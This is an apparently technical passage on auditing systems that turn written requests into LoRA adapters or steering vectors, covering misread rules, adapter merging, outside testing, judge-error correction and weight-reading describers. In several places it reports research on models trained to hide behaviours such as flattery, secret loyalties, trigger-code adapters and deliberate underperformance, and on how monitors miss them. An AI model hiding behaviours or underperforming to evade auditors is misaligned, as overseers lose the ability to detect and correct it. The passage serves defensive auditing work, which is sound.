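The misreading is more than twice as common among the successes as among the attempts. When the chatbot correctly declines and the member is dissatisfied, the supervisor sees a failure and may well tell the chatbot to be more helpful.

Zheng and colleagues found an example of success for the wrong reason when they studied how SHINE's adapters interact with a prompt and the model's own knowledge. They put one invented fact in an adapter and another in the prompt, then asked a question that required both. The model answered correctly 96.4 percent of the time. They then added a second pair of facts with the same relations but different names, so that the model had to follow the links between the facts to pick the right answer. Accuracy fell below 2 percent. In the first test, the model had apparently been choosing the only answer of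 the right kind, and a success signal based on that test would have counted almost all of its answers as correct. When the first fact came from the model's own knowledge and the second from the prompt, accuracy stayed at about 80 percent in both tests.

A broader success signal would catch more. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) used the Claw-Eval benchmark for a similar system. Claw-Eval checks the agent's tool calls and logs as well as its final message. *Hippo* (2026), a memory system for agents, also reviews attempts that it classifies as having succeeded for the wrong reasons. Either approach would help the gym manager only if the checker had access to the rule on medical advice.

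### Adding skills together

An agent may need several skills at once, and the simplest way to combine their adapters is to add them. *LatentSkill* tested this on 31 tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, adding the adapter for those tasks to one for picking up and placing objects.

| Adapter | Tasks completed, of 31 |
|---|---|
| Lamp skill only | 21 |
| Two adapters added together | 20 |
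| One adapter from both texts joined together | 19 |
| Adapters for separate parts, with shared parts included once | 25 |

Both skills contain the same general advice, so adding their adapters roughly doubles its effect. That is risky because success on ALFWorld collapses at 1.2 times the generated strength. The best method split the skills into parts, generated an adapter for each part and counted the shared parts only once. It also succeeded on every task where the lamp skill alone had succeeded. With so few tasks, a difference of four is only suggestive.

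The interpreter had trained on single skills, and the joined text was unlike anything in that training. An operator who merges two requests into one long request could therefore introduce a new reading error, even though the interpreter can then see everything at once.

Putting related facts in one adapter can also mix them up. When Zheng and colleagues gave SHINE two parallel facts and asked about the subject of one, the model answered with the correct object 47.6 percent of the time and with the other fact's object 46.1 percent of the time. Its answers seem to have depended on the kind of question but not on whom the question was about.

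Merging many adapters also loses detail. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in a model's answers about documents. With Doc-to-LoRA, the score was 66.8 when each document had its own adapter. Their best merging method scored 50.7 for two documents, 29.8 for five and 21.0 for ten. Simply adding ten adapters together scored 0.6.

vSFT's adapters survived merging better. The team merged the adapters from successful tasks into one and used it for all tasks, with no further feedback. On both benchmarks, this clearly beat vSFT's first attempt, including on tasks that had not contributed adapters. A written summary of the same kind of feedback, kept in the prompt, barely helped. The likely difference from the document test is that household tasks share many lessons, while each document has its own facts. If so, merging keeps what the adapters have in common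 and loses much of the rest.

### How a misreading could become permanent

Whether merging removes a misreading depends on how many adapters share it. Averaging n adapters divides an error in one of them by n, but leaves an error shared by all of them unchanged. In vSFT, every adapter for a benchmark starts from the same system prompt, so a misreading of that prompt could affect them all, while a misreading of one task's feedback would probably affect only one. Generated adapters also resemble each other more than directly trained ones do, which may make shared errors more likely.

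The *vSFT* team used a weighted version of a method called TIES, which is less predictable than averaging. For each weight in the model, standard TIES first sets the smallest changes to zero. It then finds whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total, and averages only the non-zero changes on the winning side. Suppose one of ten adapters contains a misreading that changes a weight by −0.4:

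| Change in the other nine adapters | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 each | +0.05 | +0.1 |
| 0 each | −0.04 | −0.4 |

In the first case, TIES removes the misreading completely. In the second, TIES keeps the misreading at full strength because the other adapters don't change that weight, so even a rare error can persist.

vSFT adds to the risk by merging only the adapters from successful tasks. In the gym example, 23 percent of the successes came from a misread rule. Once a developer loads the merged adapter for every member, the misreading no longer disappears at the end of an attempt.

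Developers can undo a merge if they keep the separate adapters and the texts they came from, but they first have to find the faulty adapter. Removing it may not remove its whole effect, because software often stores a model's intermediate results for a long text and reuses them. In a *vSFT* test, the original model continued from results stored while an adapter was on. Its score for finding numbers in a text fell from 28.3 to 14.2, though some other scores rose. An operator who withdraws a faulty adapter should also clear these stored results.

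Some developers permanently add the adapter to the model's weights. This can change the model's behaviour because rounding alters small updates. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 models before and after this step. Only three met its standard, which required the same answer on at least 99 percent of test prompts and nearly the same main results. Test results for the separate adapter may therefore not hold once it is added to the weights.

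An error could also spread through the feedback. A model with a faulty merged adapter produces faulty attempts, a supervisor draws lessons from them, and the interpreter turns those lessons into new adapters. Deleting the original adapter would not remove the new ones. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the equivalent process in written memories "error reproduction". They found links between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with this process. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, their own system, which discards each lesson after use, beat one that stored lessons. That comparison is only indirect evidence, because their system also chose how to use its past experience for each task.

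Nobody appears to have measured whether a misreading survives when generated adapters are merged. The *vSFT* results give the merged adapter's success rate, which would not show rule violations that leave success unaffected. Yang and colleagues say they did not test conflicting sources. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) proposes checking that an adapter fits its base model and has more than a trivial effect, and only 7.5 percent of 80 public adapters passed. An adapter that strongly and consistently does the opposite of what was requested would pass both checks.

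## How can the pipeline be tested from the outside?

An outside test uses only requests, questions and answers, and leaves the generated weights unopened. Nobody appears to have published a complete audit of this kind for an interpreter, but most of the parts exist. The audit below is a proposal assembled from them:

1. For each request, write down what should change and what should stay the same, and choose questions for both.
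2. Put the questions to four versions of the target model.
3. Reword, reverse or replace the request, generate a new update each time, and repeat the questions.
4. Run the same safety and ability tests on every configured model.
5. Correct the results for marking errors, and calculate their uncertainty from the number of requests.
6. Decide which updates to approve, and log enough to identify them later.

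### Four versions of the target model

The four versions are the unmodified model, the model with the request in its prompt, the model with a directly trained adapter, and the configured model. They should answer the same questions with the same sampling settings. For the gym manager's rule, "do not give medical advice", some questions should fall under the rule (the dose of a painkiller), some outside it (opening hours) and some near the border (stretches for a sore back).

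The directly trained adapter takes the most work because somebody has to write examples of good answers. Those examples can cover what the request leaves out, such as telling a member with chest pain to call an ambulance. This version therefore helps to separate a gap in the request from an error by the interpreter. The pattern of passes and failures then points to one of the four sources of drift, or to a faulty test:

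| Unmodified | Request in prompt | Directly trained | Generated | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Reading error or strength error |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | The request leaves something out |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The model lacks the ability, or the test is wrong |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Side effect, or a reading error if the rule covers the question |
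| Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Side effect of training this behaviour into an update |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | No fault found, but no sign that the update did anything |

If only the configured model fails, the tester can vary the update's strength to tell a weak update from a misread request. If the prompted model fails too, the request may lack a detail, or the model may have misread a complete request. The tester can add the detail and test both models again. If both then pass, the original request was incomplete.

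*LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports Text-to-LoRA results for all four versions, but only as averages over whole benchmarks. Sorting failures into these patterns requires the result for each question.

The directly trained update should also be of the same kind as the generated one. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, HyperSteer made the 2B model's English answers slightly less relevant than a directly trained LoRA adapter did, but RePS, which trains its steering vectors directly, reduced relevance even more. The interpreter therefore seems to add some damage when HyperSteer is compared with LoRA but none when it is compared with RePS, though HyperSteer also expressed the concept less strongly than RePS did.

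The prompted model has to receive exactly the same text as the interpreter. *vSFT* makes this kind of comparison on tasks that both vSFT and the prompt-based method had failed at first, supplying the same written reflections through an adapter instead of the prompt. Without this step, the two methods would have worked from different feedback, because they fail in different ways.

### Changing the request

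Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they have no list of correct answers. They change the input and check whether the output changes as it should. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 rules of this kind and ran 36 of them on three language models, in about 561,000 groups of tests. The simplest rule is that paraphrasing the input should not change the output. To apply it to an interpreter, the tester paraphrases the request, generates a new update and asks the same questions.

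TeNet, a system for robots, has had such a test. It turns a written description into a complete controller of about 40,000 weights for a simulated robot. Bighashdel and Luck (2026), in *TeNet*, trained it on ten tasks, with ten plain descriptions of each, and then tried increasingly complex paraphrases:

| Text encoder | Plain descriptions | Moderate paraphrases | Complex paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
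| Llama | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The failure rate rose from 1 percent on plain descriptions to 11 percent on complex paraphrases with Llama, and to 18 percent with BERT, an older encoder. A test with plain descriptions alone would have shown no difference between the encoders. An operator whose users write in their own words would see at least ten times the failure rate measured on plain descriptions, although Bighashdel and Luck call the decline in performance graceful.

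Prompted models are also sensitive to wording. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a small Llama model scored 0.913 on a task with one prompt and 0.551 with a neutral rewording. The tester should therefore give each paraphrase to the prompted model too, and subtract its drop in score from the configured model's. In *LatentSkill*'s paraphrase test, scores fell 6.4 points with adapters and 2.2 with prompts, which leaves 4.2 points that the model's general sensitivity to wording doesn't explain.

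Some failures will be false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can change the meaning by accident, and that two different answers can both be acceptable. A person should read the paraphrases before anyone generates updates from them.

Pairs of opposite requests test whether the behaviour changes completely, as it should. The tester should count a pair as passed only if both requests produce the right behaviour. An interpreter that ignores every "not" would get one request right in each pair, so it would pass 50 percent of the requests but none of the pairs.

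This test, too, needs the prompted model as a control, because that model may also ignore the "not". Yoon and colleagues measured that failure and found that a model often favours one answer under negation. If that answer happens to be acceptable, the model seems to have followed the "not", so the test needs many different subjects.

The test should include more cases of negation than of vague wording. *Sentence Smith* (2025) made small changes to the meaning of sentences and checked whether embedding models detected them. Reversing a statement caused errors in 29 percent of cases, and making it less specific caused errors in 10 percent.

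An added exception should change only the answers it covers. If the gym manager adds "except to tell people when to call an ambulance", the chatbot should change its answer about chest pain but not its answer about painkillers. A tester who asked only about chest pain would not notice if the interpreter had dropped the whole rule.

Requests with numbers allow a finer test, because the tester can compare the amount requested with the amount delivered. Bighashdel and Luck asked for a simulated robot to run at speeds absent from training, between 0.225 and 2.025 metres per second, and the generated controllers matched them closely. When they requested 3.5, the robot reached only about 3. They attribute the shortfall to the robot's physical limits, but the range of target speeds also ended at 3.0, so the generator may not have learned to go beyond it. For a language model, the tester could request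 answers of 50, 100, 200 and 500 words and plot the actual lengths.

Irrelevant or random text shows how much of an update's effect has nothing to do with the request. If S is the score on the requested behaviour, the share that depends on the request is

(S_request − S_random) / (S_request − S_unmodified)

Suppose the chatbot declines 40 percent of medical questions when unmodified, 90 percent with an adapter generated from the rule, and 70 percent with an adapter generated from a cake recipe. Then (90 − 70)/(90 − 40), or 40 percent, of the improvement depends on the rule. Charakorn and colleagues ran a version of this test with mismatched descriptions, but the tester needs the unmodified model's score as well as the drop in score to calculate this share.

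The last group of requests should be unlike the training set. Randomly chosen held-out requests are too easy a test if each closely resembles a training request. For one robot task with varying goals, TeNet's success on held-out goals rose from 0.80 with 50 training variants to 0.99 with 1,600, and Bighashdel and Luck suggest that this may be partly because the gap between training and test goals shrank. The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA also does better on tasks similar to its training data. The tester should therefore group results by distance from the nearest training request and include some kinds of request that resemble nothing in the training set.

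### Safety, ability and unexpected changes

An auditor should also run a fixed set of tests on every configured model, unrelated to the model's request. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu et al., 2026) provides a suitable set for models that have had ordinary fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless. It averages the refusal rates on seven sets of harmful prompts and separately counts refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming. It also tests general ability, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect average. The auditor should also check each of the seven rates, since models from the same family can differ between benchmarks.

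An operator can add tests chosen for the particular update. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* describes a method that ranks the likely side effects of a steering vector before anyone uses it. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the side effects, so an operator shouldn't skip testing a behaviour just because the new vector points away from it.

Fixed tests find only what their designers thought of, so some methods search for unexpected differences between two models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model describing the differences in plain words did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. These probabilities can reveal a change that the answers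 don't show, even on text unrelated to the change. For example, the gym chatbot might have become much more likely to name a dose, even if that isn't yet its most likely answer.

The hit rates of recent audits suggest how much an open-ended search can miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to admit them. An AI agent questioned each model and then had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an agent look for harmful fine-tuning, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1 percent of harmless models.

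| Audit | Tools | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviours | Chat only | 35.5 |
| Hidden behaviours | Chat plus the best additional tool | 58.0 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Questions to the models before and after | 1.4 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | One fixed safety benchmark | 19.4 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Training data only | 23.1 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | All tools | 56.2 |

The best additional tool in AuditBench used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. It outperformed every tool that needed access to the weights, even though it had no such access.

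An interpreter's mistakes should be easier to find than these, because the auditor knows the request and nobody has trained the model to hide anything. But a generated adapter has no training examples of its own, and reading training examples was the most useful single tool in Egler and colleagues' audits. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because their test included only 100 audits of harmless models, so a rate of 1 percent corresponds to one audit.

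### When a model marks the answers

An audit with thousands of answers will probably use a judge model to mark them. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge accepts a good answer, q₀ the probability that it rejects a bad one, and θ the true share of good answers. The share it accepts is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

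θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose 95 percent of the gym chatbot's answers obey the rule, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the answers that obey it and rejects 70 percent of those that don't (q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the values in Lee and colleagues' main example). The judge then accepts 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87 percent of all answers, and the correction recovers the true figure, (0.87 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.95. But the judge rejects 13 percent of all answers, and 9.5 of those 13 percentage points are answers that obey the rule, so a person has to read the rejected answers before anyone attributes the failures to the interpreter.

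To estimate the judge's two error rates, people have to mark some answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-marked answers were enough to narrow the 95 percent confidence interval to 10 percentage points.

Comparing versions is riskier because the judge may make different errors on each. Suppose the prompted and configured models both give good answers 90 percent of the time (θ = 0.9), and the judge accepts 30 percent of the bad answers from each. It accepts 90 percent of the prompted model's good answers but only 80 percent of the configured model's, perhaps because the configured model's answers are curt. The raw scores are then 0.84 and 0.75. If the tester corrects both using the prompted model's error rates, the scores become 0.90 and 0.75, and the false gap widens from 9 points to 15.

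Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. He measures a judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model and 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model. Using the same error rates for both models reversed the sign of a comparison. The four versions in an audit share a target model, which may help, but people should still mark a sample from each version.

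### How many requests and how many prompts

One misreading can affect every answer from an adapter, so 20 answers from the same adapter provide much less information than 20 answers from different ones. If each request has m prompts and results within an adapter have a correlation of ρ, then N answers are worth

N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. With 100 requests, 20 prompts each and ρ = 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, and the 2,000 answers are worth about 123. If the configured models fail on 10 percent of the prompts, a calculation that ignores the correlation gives a margin of error of 1.3 points. The correct margin is about 5.3.

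The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but Cheng, Shi and Li's conflict questions give a rough check. Most of their 72 facts either passed or failed on every wording, and the counts imply a correlation of about 0.7. Correlation between questions also affects ordinary evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test tripled when he accounted for many questions sharing a passage.

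More prompts per request hardly help. Even with unlimited prompts, 100 requests could never be worth more than 100/0.8 = 125 independent answers. The same 2,000 answers go much further with more requests:

| Requests | Prompts for each | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 123 |
| 400 | 5 | 476 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,111 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

Generating extra adapters takes little compute, but someone has to write each request and decide what it should change. A few requests should still be tested with 20 or more prompts each, because a single prompt can't show whether an adapter fails always or only sometimes.

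*Please Reach Out* (2026), which studied how models respond to people who mention mental health problems, averaged the results for all prompts about each of 42 symptoms and treated the averages as 42 observations. An auditor could take the same simple, cautious approach by averaging the scores within each request and treating each average as one observation. The auditor could also resample whole requests at random many times and measure how much the result varies, which is how the software library *evalci* (2026) calculates its intervals. The textbook formula, based on the central limit theorem, is a poor choice for small audits; *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred data points.

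Using the same requests and questions for all four versions makes the comparison more precise. A hard question tends to be hard for every version, so comparing scores question by question removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. If two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Four versions allow six pairwise comparisons, so the auditor should require stronger evidence for each one than for a single planned comparison.

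An interpreter may pass every test. If the auditor draws 300 requests independently, tests each one and finds no failures, the highest failure rate p that is compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1 percent. For 100 requests with 20 prompts each and no failures, the limit is about 3 percent of requests. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would wrongly give 0.15 percent.

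The limit applies only to the mix of requests in the sample. If 15 of the 300 requests were prohibitions, the failure rate for prohibitions could still be as high as 18 percent. To get the 1 percent limit for prohibitions alone, an auditor needs to test 300 of them. A judge that misses 30 percent of bad answers raises the limit from 1 to about 1.4 percent, even if people recheck every answer it rejects.

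### Approving the interpreter or each update

An operator can test the interpreter once and then trust its updates, or check every update before use. Testing once takes less work per request. It also makes the full four-way comparison realistic, since that requires training an adapter directly, which nobody will do for each new request. But a 1 percent failure rate still means 100 faulty adapters in 10,000, and the operator won't know which ones. The operator also can't keep relying on the test once users start to make new kinds of request, or once the developer changes the interpreter, its encoder or the target model.

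A check of each update can find the faulty ones. If an adapter breaks the rule on a fraction f of the questions that the rule covers, k such questions expose it with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

Ten questions are almost certain to catch an adapter that always fails. They have a 97 percent chance of catching one that fails 30 percent of the time, but only a 40 percent chance of catching one that fails 5 percent of the time. Someone also has to write suitable questions for every request, and a model given that job may misread the request in the same way as the interpreter.

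False alarms add to the work of testing. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 updates are faulty, and a general auditing agent has the 56.2 percent detection rate and 1 percent false alarm rate that Egler and colleagues report. It would flag 56 faulty updates and 99 good ones, and miss 44 faulty ones. Questions written for the particular request should do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

How much an operator tests an update should probably depend on how long it stays in use. For a gym chatbot that answers thousands of members with one adapter, 20 test questions add almost no work. vSFT may generate ten adapters for one household task and use each for a single attempt, so testing them all would take longer than the task. HyperSteer's best variant computes a new vector for every question, so the operator can't approve an update in advance and can only test the interpreter with a given request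 on many questions and monitor the answers. By contrast, Compliance2LoRA's eight switches allow only 256 adapters, so an operator could test all of them with 20 prompts each, 5,120 in total.

For an important rule, I would use both the large test and the individual checks. The test shows which kinds of request the interpreter handles badly, so the operator can focus the checks on those.

### What to log

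An approval is useful only if the operator can show that the update in use is the one that passed. The log for each update should contain:

- **The request**, word for word. For vSFT, this includes the system prompt, the worked examples and all the feedback in the queue.
- **The versions** of the interpreter, its text encoder and the target model, because the same request can produce a different update, or the same update a different behaviour, after any of them changes.
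- **The random seed.** LoRAGen starts from noise, so the request alone doesn't determine its adapter.
- **A hash of the update**, a short code computed from all its numbers. If any number changes, the hash almost certainly does too.
- **The strength** and the layers to which it applies. An operator can double an adapter's effect when loading it, without changing the stored file or its hash.

Saving the update is safer than relying on the seed to recreate it, since small differences in software or hardware may prevent an exact copy. At two bytes per number, a Text-to-LoRA adapter for Mistral takes up about 7 megabytes. Saving matters most for vSFT, where each new adapter replaces the last, so the adapter used in a failed attempt is lost unless it is saved.

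The test results belong in the same record. In SafeTune, Seth and colleagues already do something similar by storing the measured drop in refusals with each fine-tuned model they produce. For a generated adapter, the record should also list the test questions and their marks, so that when a member complains about an answer, the operator can see whether anyone tested that kind of question.

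## What can be read from the generated weights and activations themselves?

An operator who has generated an adapter can also examine its weights without querying the configured model. Software can reduce the weights to a few statistics, and other trained models can try to describe the weights in words. This could reveal behaviour that the test questions miss. However, researchers developed nearly all of these methods on ordinary fine-tuned models, and generated updates differ from those in ways that affect the methods.

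### Statistics of an adapter

Singular value decomposition splits an update ΔW = BA into separate directions, each with a strength σ:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

A program can then measure three properties. The size is the norm ‖ΔW‖ = √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²). The spread is the stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²/σ₁², which is 8 for a rank-8 update with eight equal strengths and close to 1 if one direction dominates. The orientation is the cosine between each u and the matching direction in a reference adapter. These properties depend only on the product BA, so different pairs of B and A with the same product give the same values. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem by converting every adapter to a standard form. A network can then predict an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights alone.

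*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) applied such statistics to 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy adapters from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Fourteen were trained by DPO with the preferences reversed, eight to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Another ten were steering vectors converted directly into weights, and four came from a pilot study.

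A simple classifier correctly classified all 11 test cases as healthy or altered adapters. It also separated harmful from unhelpful adapters with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a random adapter of one kind scores higher than a random adapter of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The healthy adapters all came from ordinary fine-tuning rather than DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method. The comparison of harmful with unhelpful adapters avoids that problem, but its test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. More convincingly, the direction along which the DPO adapters varied most, found without labels, also separated the two objectives perfectly. But the adapters for each objective shared a random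 seed and differed mainly in how long they trained, so they are more like snapshots of one training run than independent cases.

The classifier's score is also only loosely related to behaviour. The adapters trained towards harmful answers complied with 26.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy adapters and 15.3 percent for the unhelpful ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the score and harmful compliance was 0.72. However, nearly all the scores were close to either 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between low-scoring and high-scoring adapters. The unhelpful adapters scored as high as the harmful ones although they complied only slightly more often than the healthy ones, so the classifier detected a change in training but did not measure how harmful it was.

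The classifier trained on DPO adapters failed completely on adapters built from steering vectors. It rated every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00), even though they had reduced the model to incoherent text. Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method.

### How generated adapters differ

An interpreter is yet another way of making adapters. Yang and colleagues compared adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with directly trained ones for the same 500 passages:

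| Target model | Source of the adapters | Average size | Average cosine between adapters | Share of energy in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Training on the passage | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Training on questions about it | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Training on the passage | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
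| Qwen3-8B | Training on questions about it | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

The last column gives the share of the whole collection's energy (its squared size) that lies along a single direction. Unlike the stable rank, it does not describe the shape of any one adapter. It is also nearly the same measurement as the cosine. If n adapters had equal sizes and the same cosine c between every pair, the share would be

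(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

which gives 88.8 percent for n = 500 and c = 0.888. The two columns therefore count as one finding, that generated adapters lie in a much more compact region than directly trained ones. A cosine of 0.888 corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

A detector built on ordinary adapters would probably be useless on generated ones. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters are 5 to 9 times as large as the directly trained ones and SHINE's are 25 to 34 times as large, so a detector based on size would flag them all. A detector based on direction could pass them all, as Paul's classifier did with the broken adapters. An operator would have to calibrate the detector on the interpreter's own output.

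Subtracting the average generated adapter first would help. Suppose each SHINE adapter consists of a common part and an individual part unrelated to the individual parts of the other adapters. The individual part then has √(1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.33 of the total length, or about 70 out of 209. That is still eight times the size of a whole adapter trained on the passage, so plenty would remain to compare after the subtraction.

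A compact region makes some faults easy to spot, such as a damaged file or an adapter from the wrong version of the interpreter. But a misread request may not stand out. If the gym manager writes "do not give medical advice" and the interpreter outputs the adapter for "give medical advice", the result is a normal adapter for a different request. This seems to be a basic limit of outlier detection, though nobody appears to have tested it on misread requests.

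The operator could instead generate adapters from the request, several paraphrases and its opposite, then subtract what the adapters have in common. If the request's adapter is closer to the opposite's adapter than to those of the paraphrases, the operator has a good reason to test that rule more heavily. The distances alone aren't enough to tell whether the adapter follows the rule, because a small change in weights can reverse a behaviour and a large one can leave it unchanged.

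### Putting weights into words

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe its own fine-tuning. They made 4,660 small adapters, each of which taught the model to bring up a particular topic when a message began with a secret code. They then trained another adapter, the describer, which could be added to any of the first set to make the model name its topic. On 100 new adapters for Qwen3-4B, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the model without the describer.

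The describer learned only that one kind of change. It scored 1.25 on adapters that taught the model a news story. When Goel and colleagues trained describers to report the secret code instead of the topic, the describers got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Although a random code is an especially hard condition to recover, requests contain conditions too. A describer might correctly report that the gym chatbot declines medical questions but leave out the exception for emergencies.

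Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a describer on nearly 600 models with a much wider range of behaviours. On AuditBench's 56 models, an auditing agent using the describer succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in that comparison. The describer itself named the right behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

The describer's main weakness is that it tends to attribute behaviours from its training set to models that don't have them. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8 percent of answers from models that did not. It had also learned to report one behaviour per model and found only 16 of the 52 behaviours in one model, which suggests it would be poor at finding side effects.

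Describers of this kind learn from labels that state what a developer meant to teach, and nobody writes such a label for a side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, used measured behaviour instead. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public hub, tested them and their base models on 1,523 harmful prompts, and trained a describer to report whether each model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category of harm. Its accuracy on models it had not seen was:

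| | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories of harm | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| New categories of harm | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |

The describer was wrong 27 to 48 percent of the time, and on Gemma's new categories it barely beat a fixed answer. Accuracy slightly understates the describer's advantage, because a fixed answer never identifies the exceptions. On a measure that weights the three answers equally, the describer scored 43.5 on Qwen's new categories and the fixed answer scored 21.7.

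### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) presents the most relevant tool for a steerer, the natural language autoencoder. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and needs no human labels. The paper names HyperSteer as the reconstructor's closest precedent.

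The explanations often get the theme right but the details wrong. For a passage about a dynasty, an explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. To test whether the explanations were connected to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took one that predicted a rhyme on "rabbit" and changed it to "mouse", along with the related words. They converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. A reviewer could check a description of a steering vector in the same way, by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

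A steering vector is the difference between two activations, h′ − h, but verbalizers are trained on single activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that verbalizers can handle such arithmetic. For combinations like king − man + woman, the explanation contained the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time at the best position, and almost never contained the subtracted word. The missing subtracted word could be a problem for prohibitions, because if a vector works by subtracting medical advice, the explanation may never mention medical advice.

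The accuracy of these readings also depends on which layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested models that answer questions about another model's activations, using target models that each concealed a secret word. With Qwen3.6-27B, the paper reports 41 percent accuracy for activations from three quarters of the way through the network and 6 percent for activations from halfway. Guessing would give at most 5 percent. A vague or wrong description may therefore result from the reviewer's choice of layer.

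### The round-trip test

With a decoder that turns updates into words, an operator can send a request through the interpreter and back:

request → generated update → description

If the decoder describes the gym manager's adapter as "gives medical advice", the operator can catch the missing "not" before any member asks a question. Whether a description that matches the instructions should reassure the operator depends on how the decoder was trained.

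The easiest way to train a decoder is to generate thousands of updates and label each with the request that produced it. The decoder learns to reverse whatever the interpreter does, including its mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' early generator, the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching* produced a vector that promoted words for morality. A decoder trained on such pairs could learn that this vector means *Tao Te Ching*, and the decoded request would match the original perfectly despite the interpreter's mistake.

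To see how much this matters, suppose the interpreter misreads 5 percent of requests, and any decoder recovers the request from 90 percent of correct updates. For misread updates, a decoder with independent training returns the original request 5 percent of the time, while one trained on the interpreter's labels does so 80 percent of the time. The share of misread updates among those that pass is then

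independent decoder: (0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

decoder with the same labels: (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

With shared labels, passing the test lowers the risk only from 5 to 4.5 percent. These rates are invented, because nobody seems to have run the test on an interpreter.

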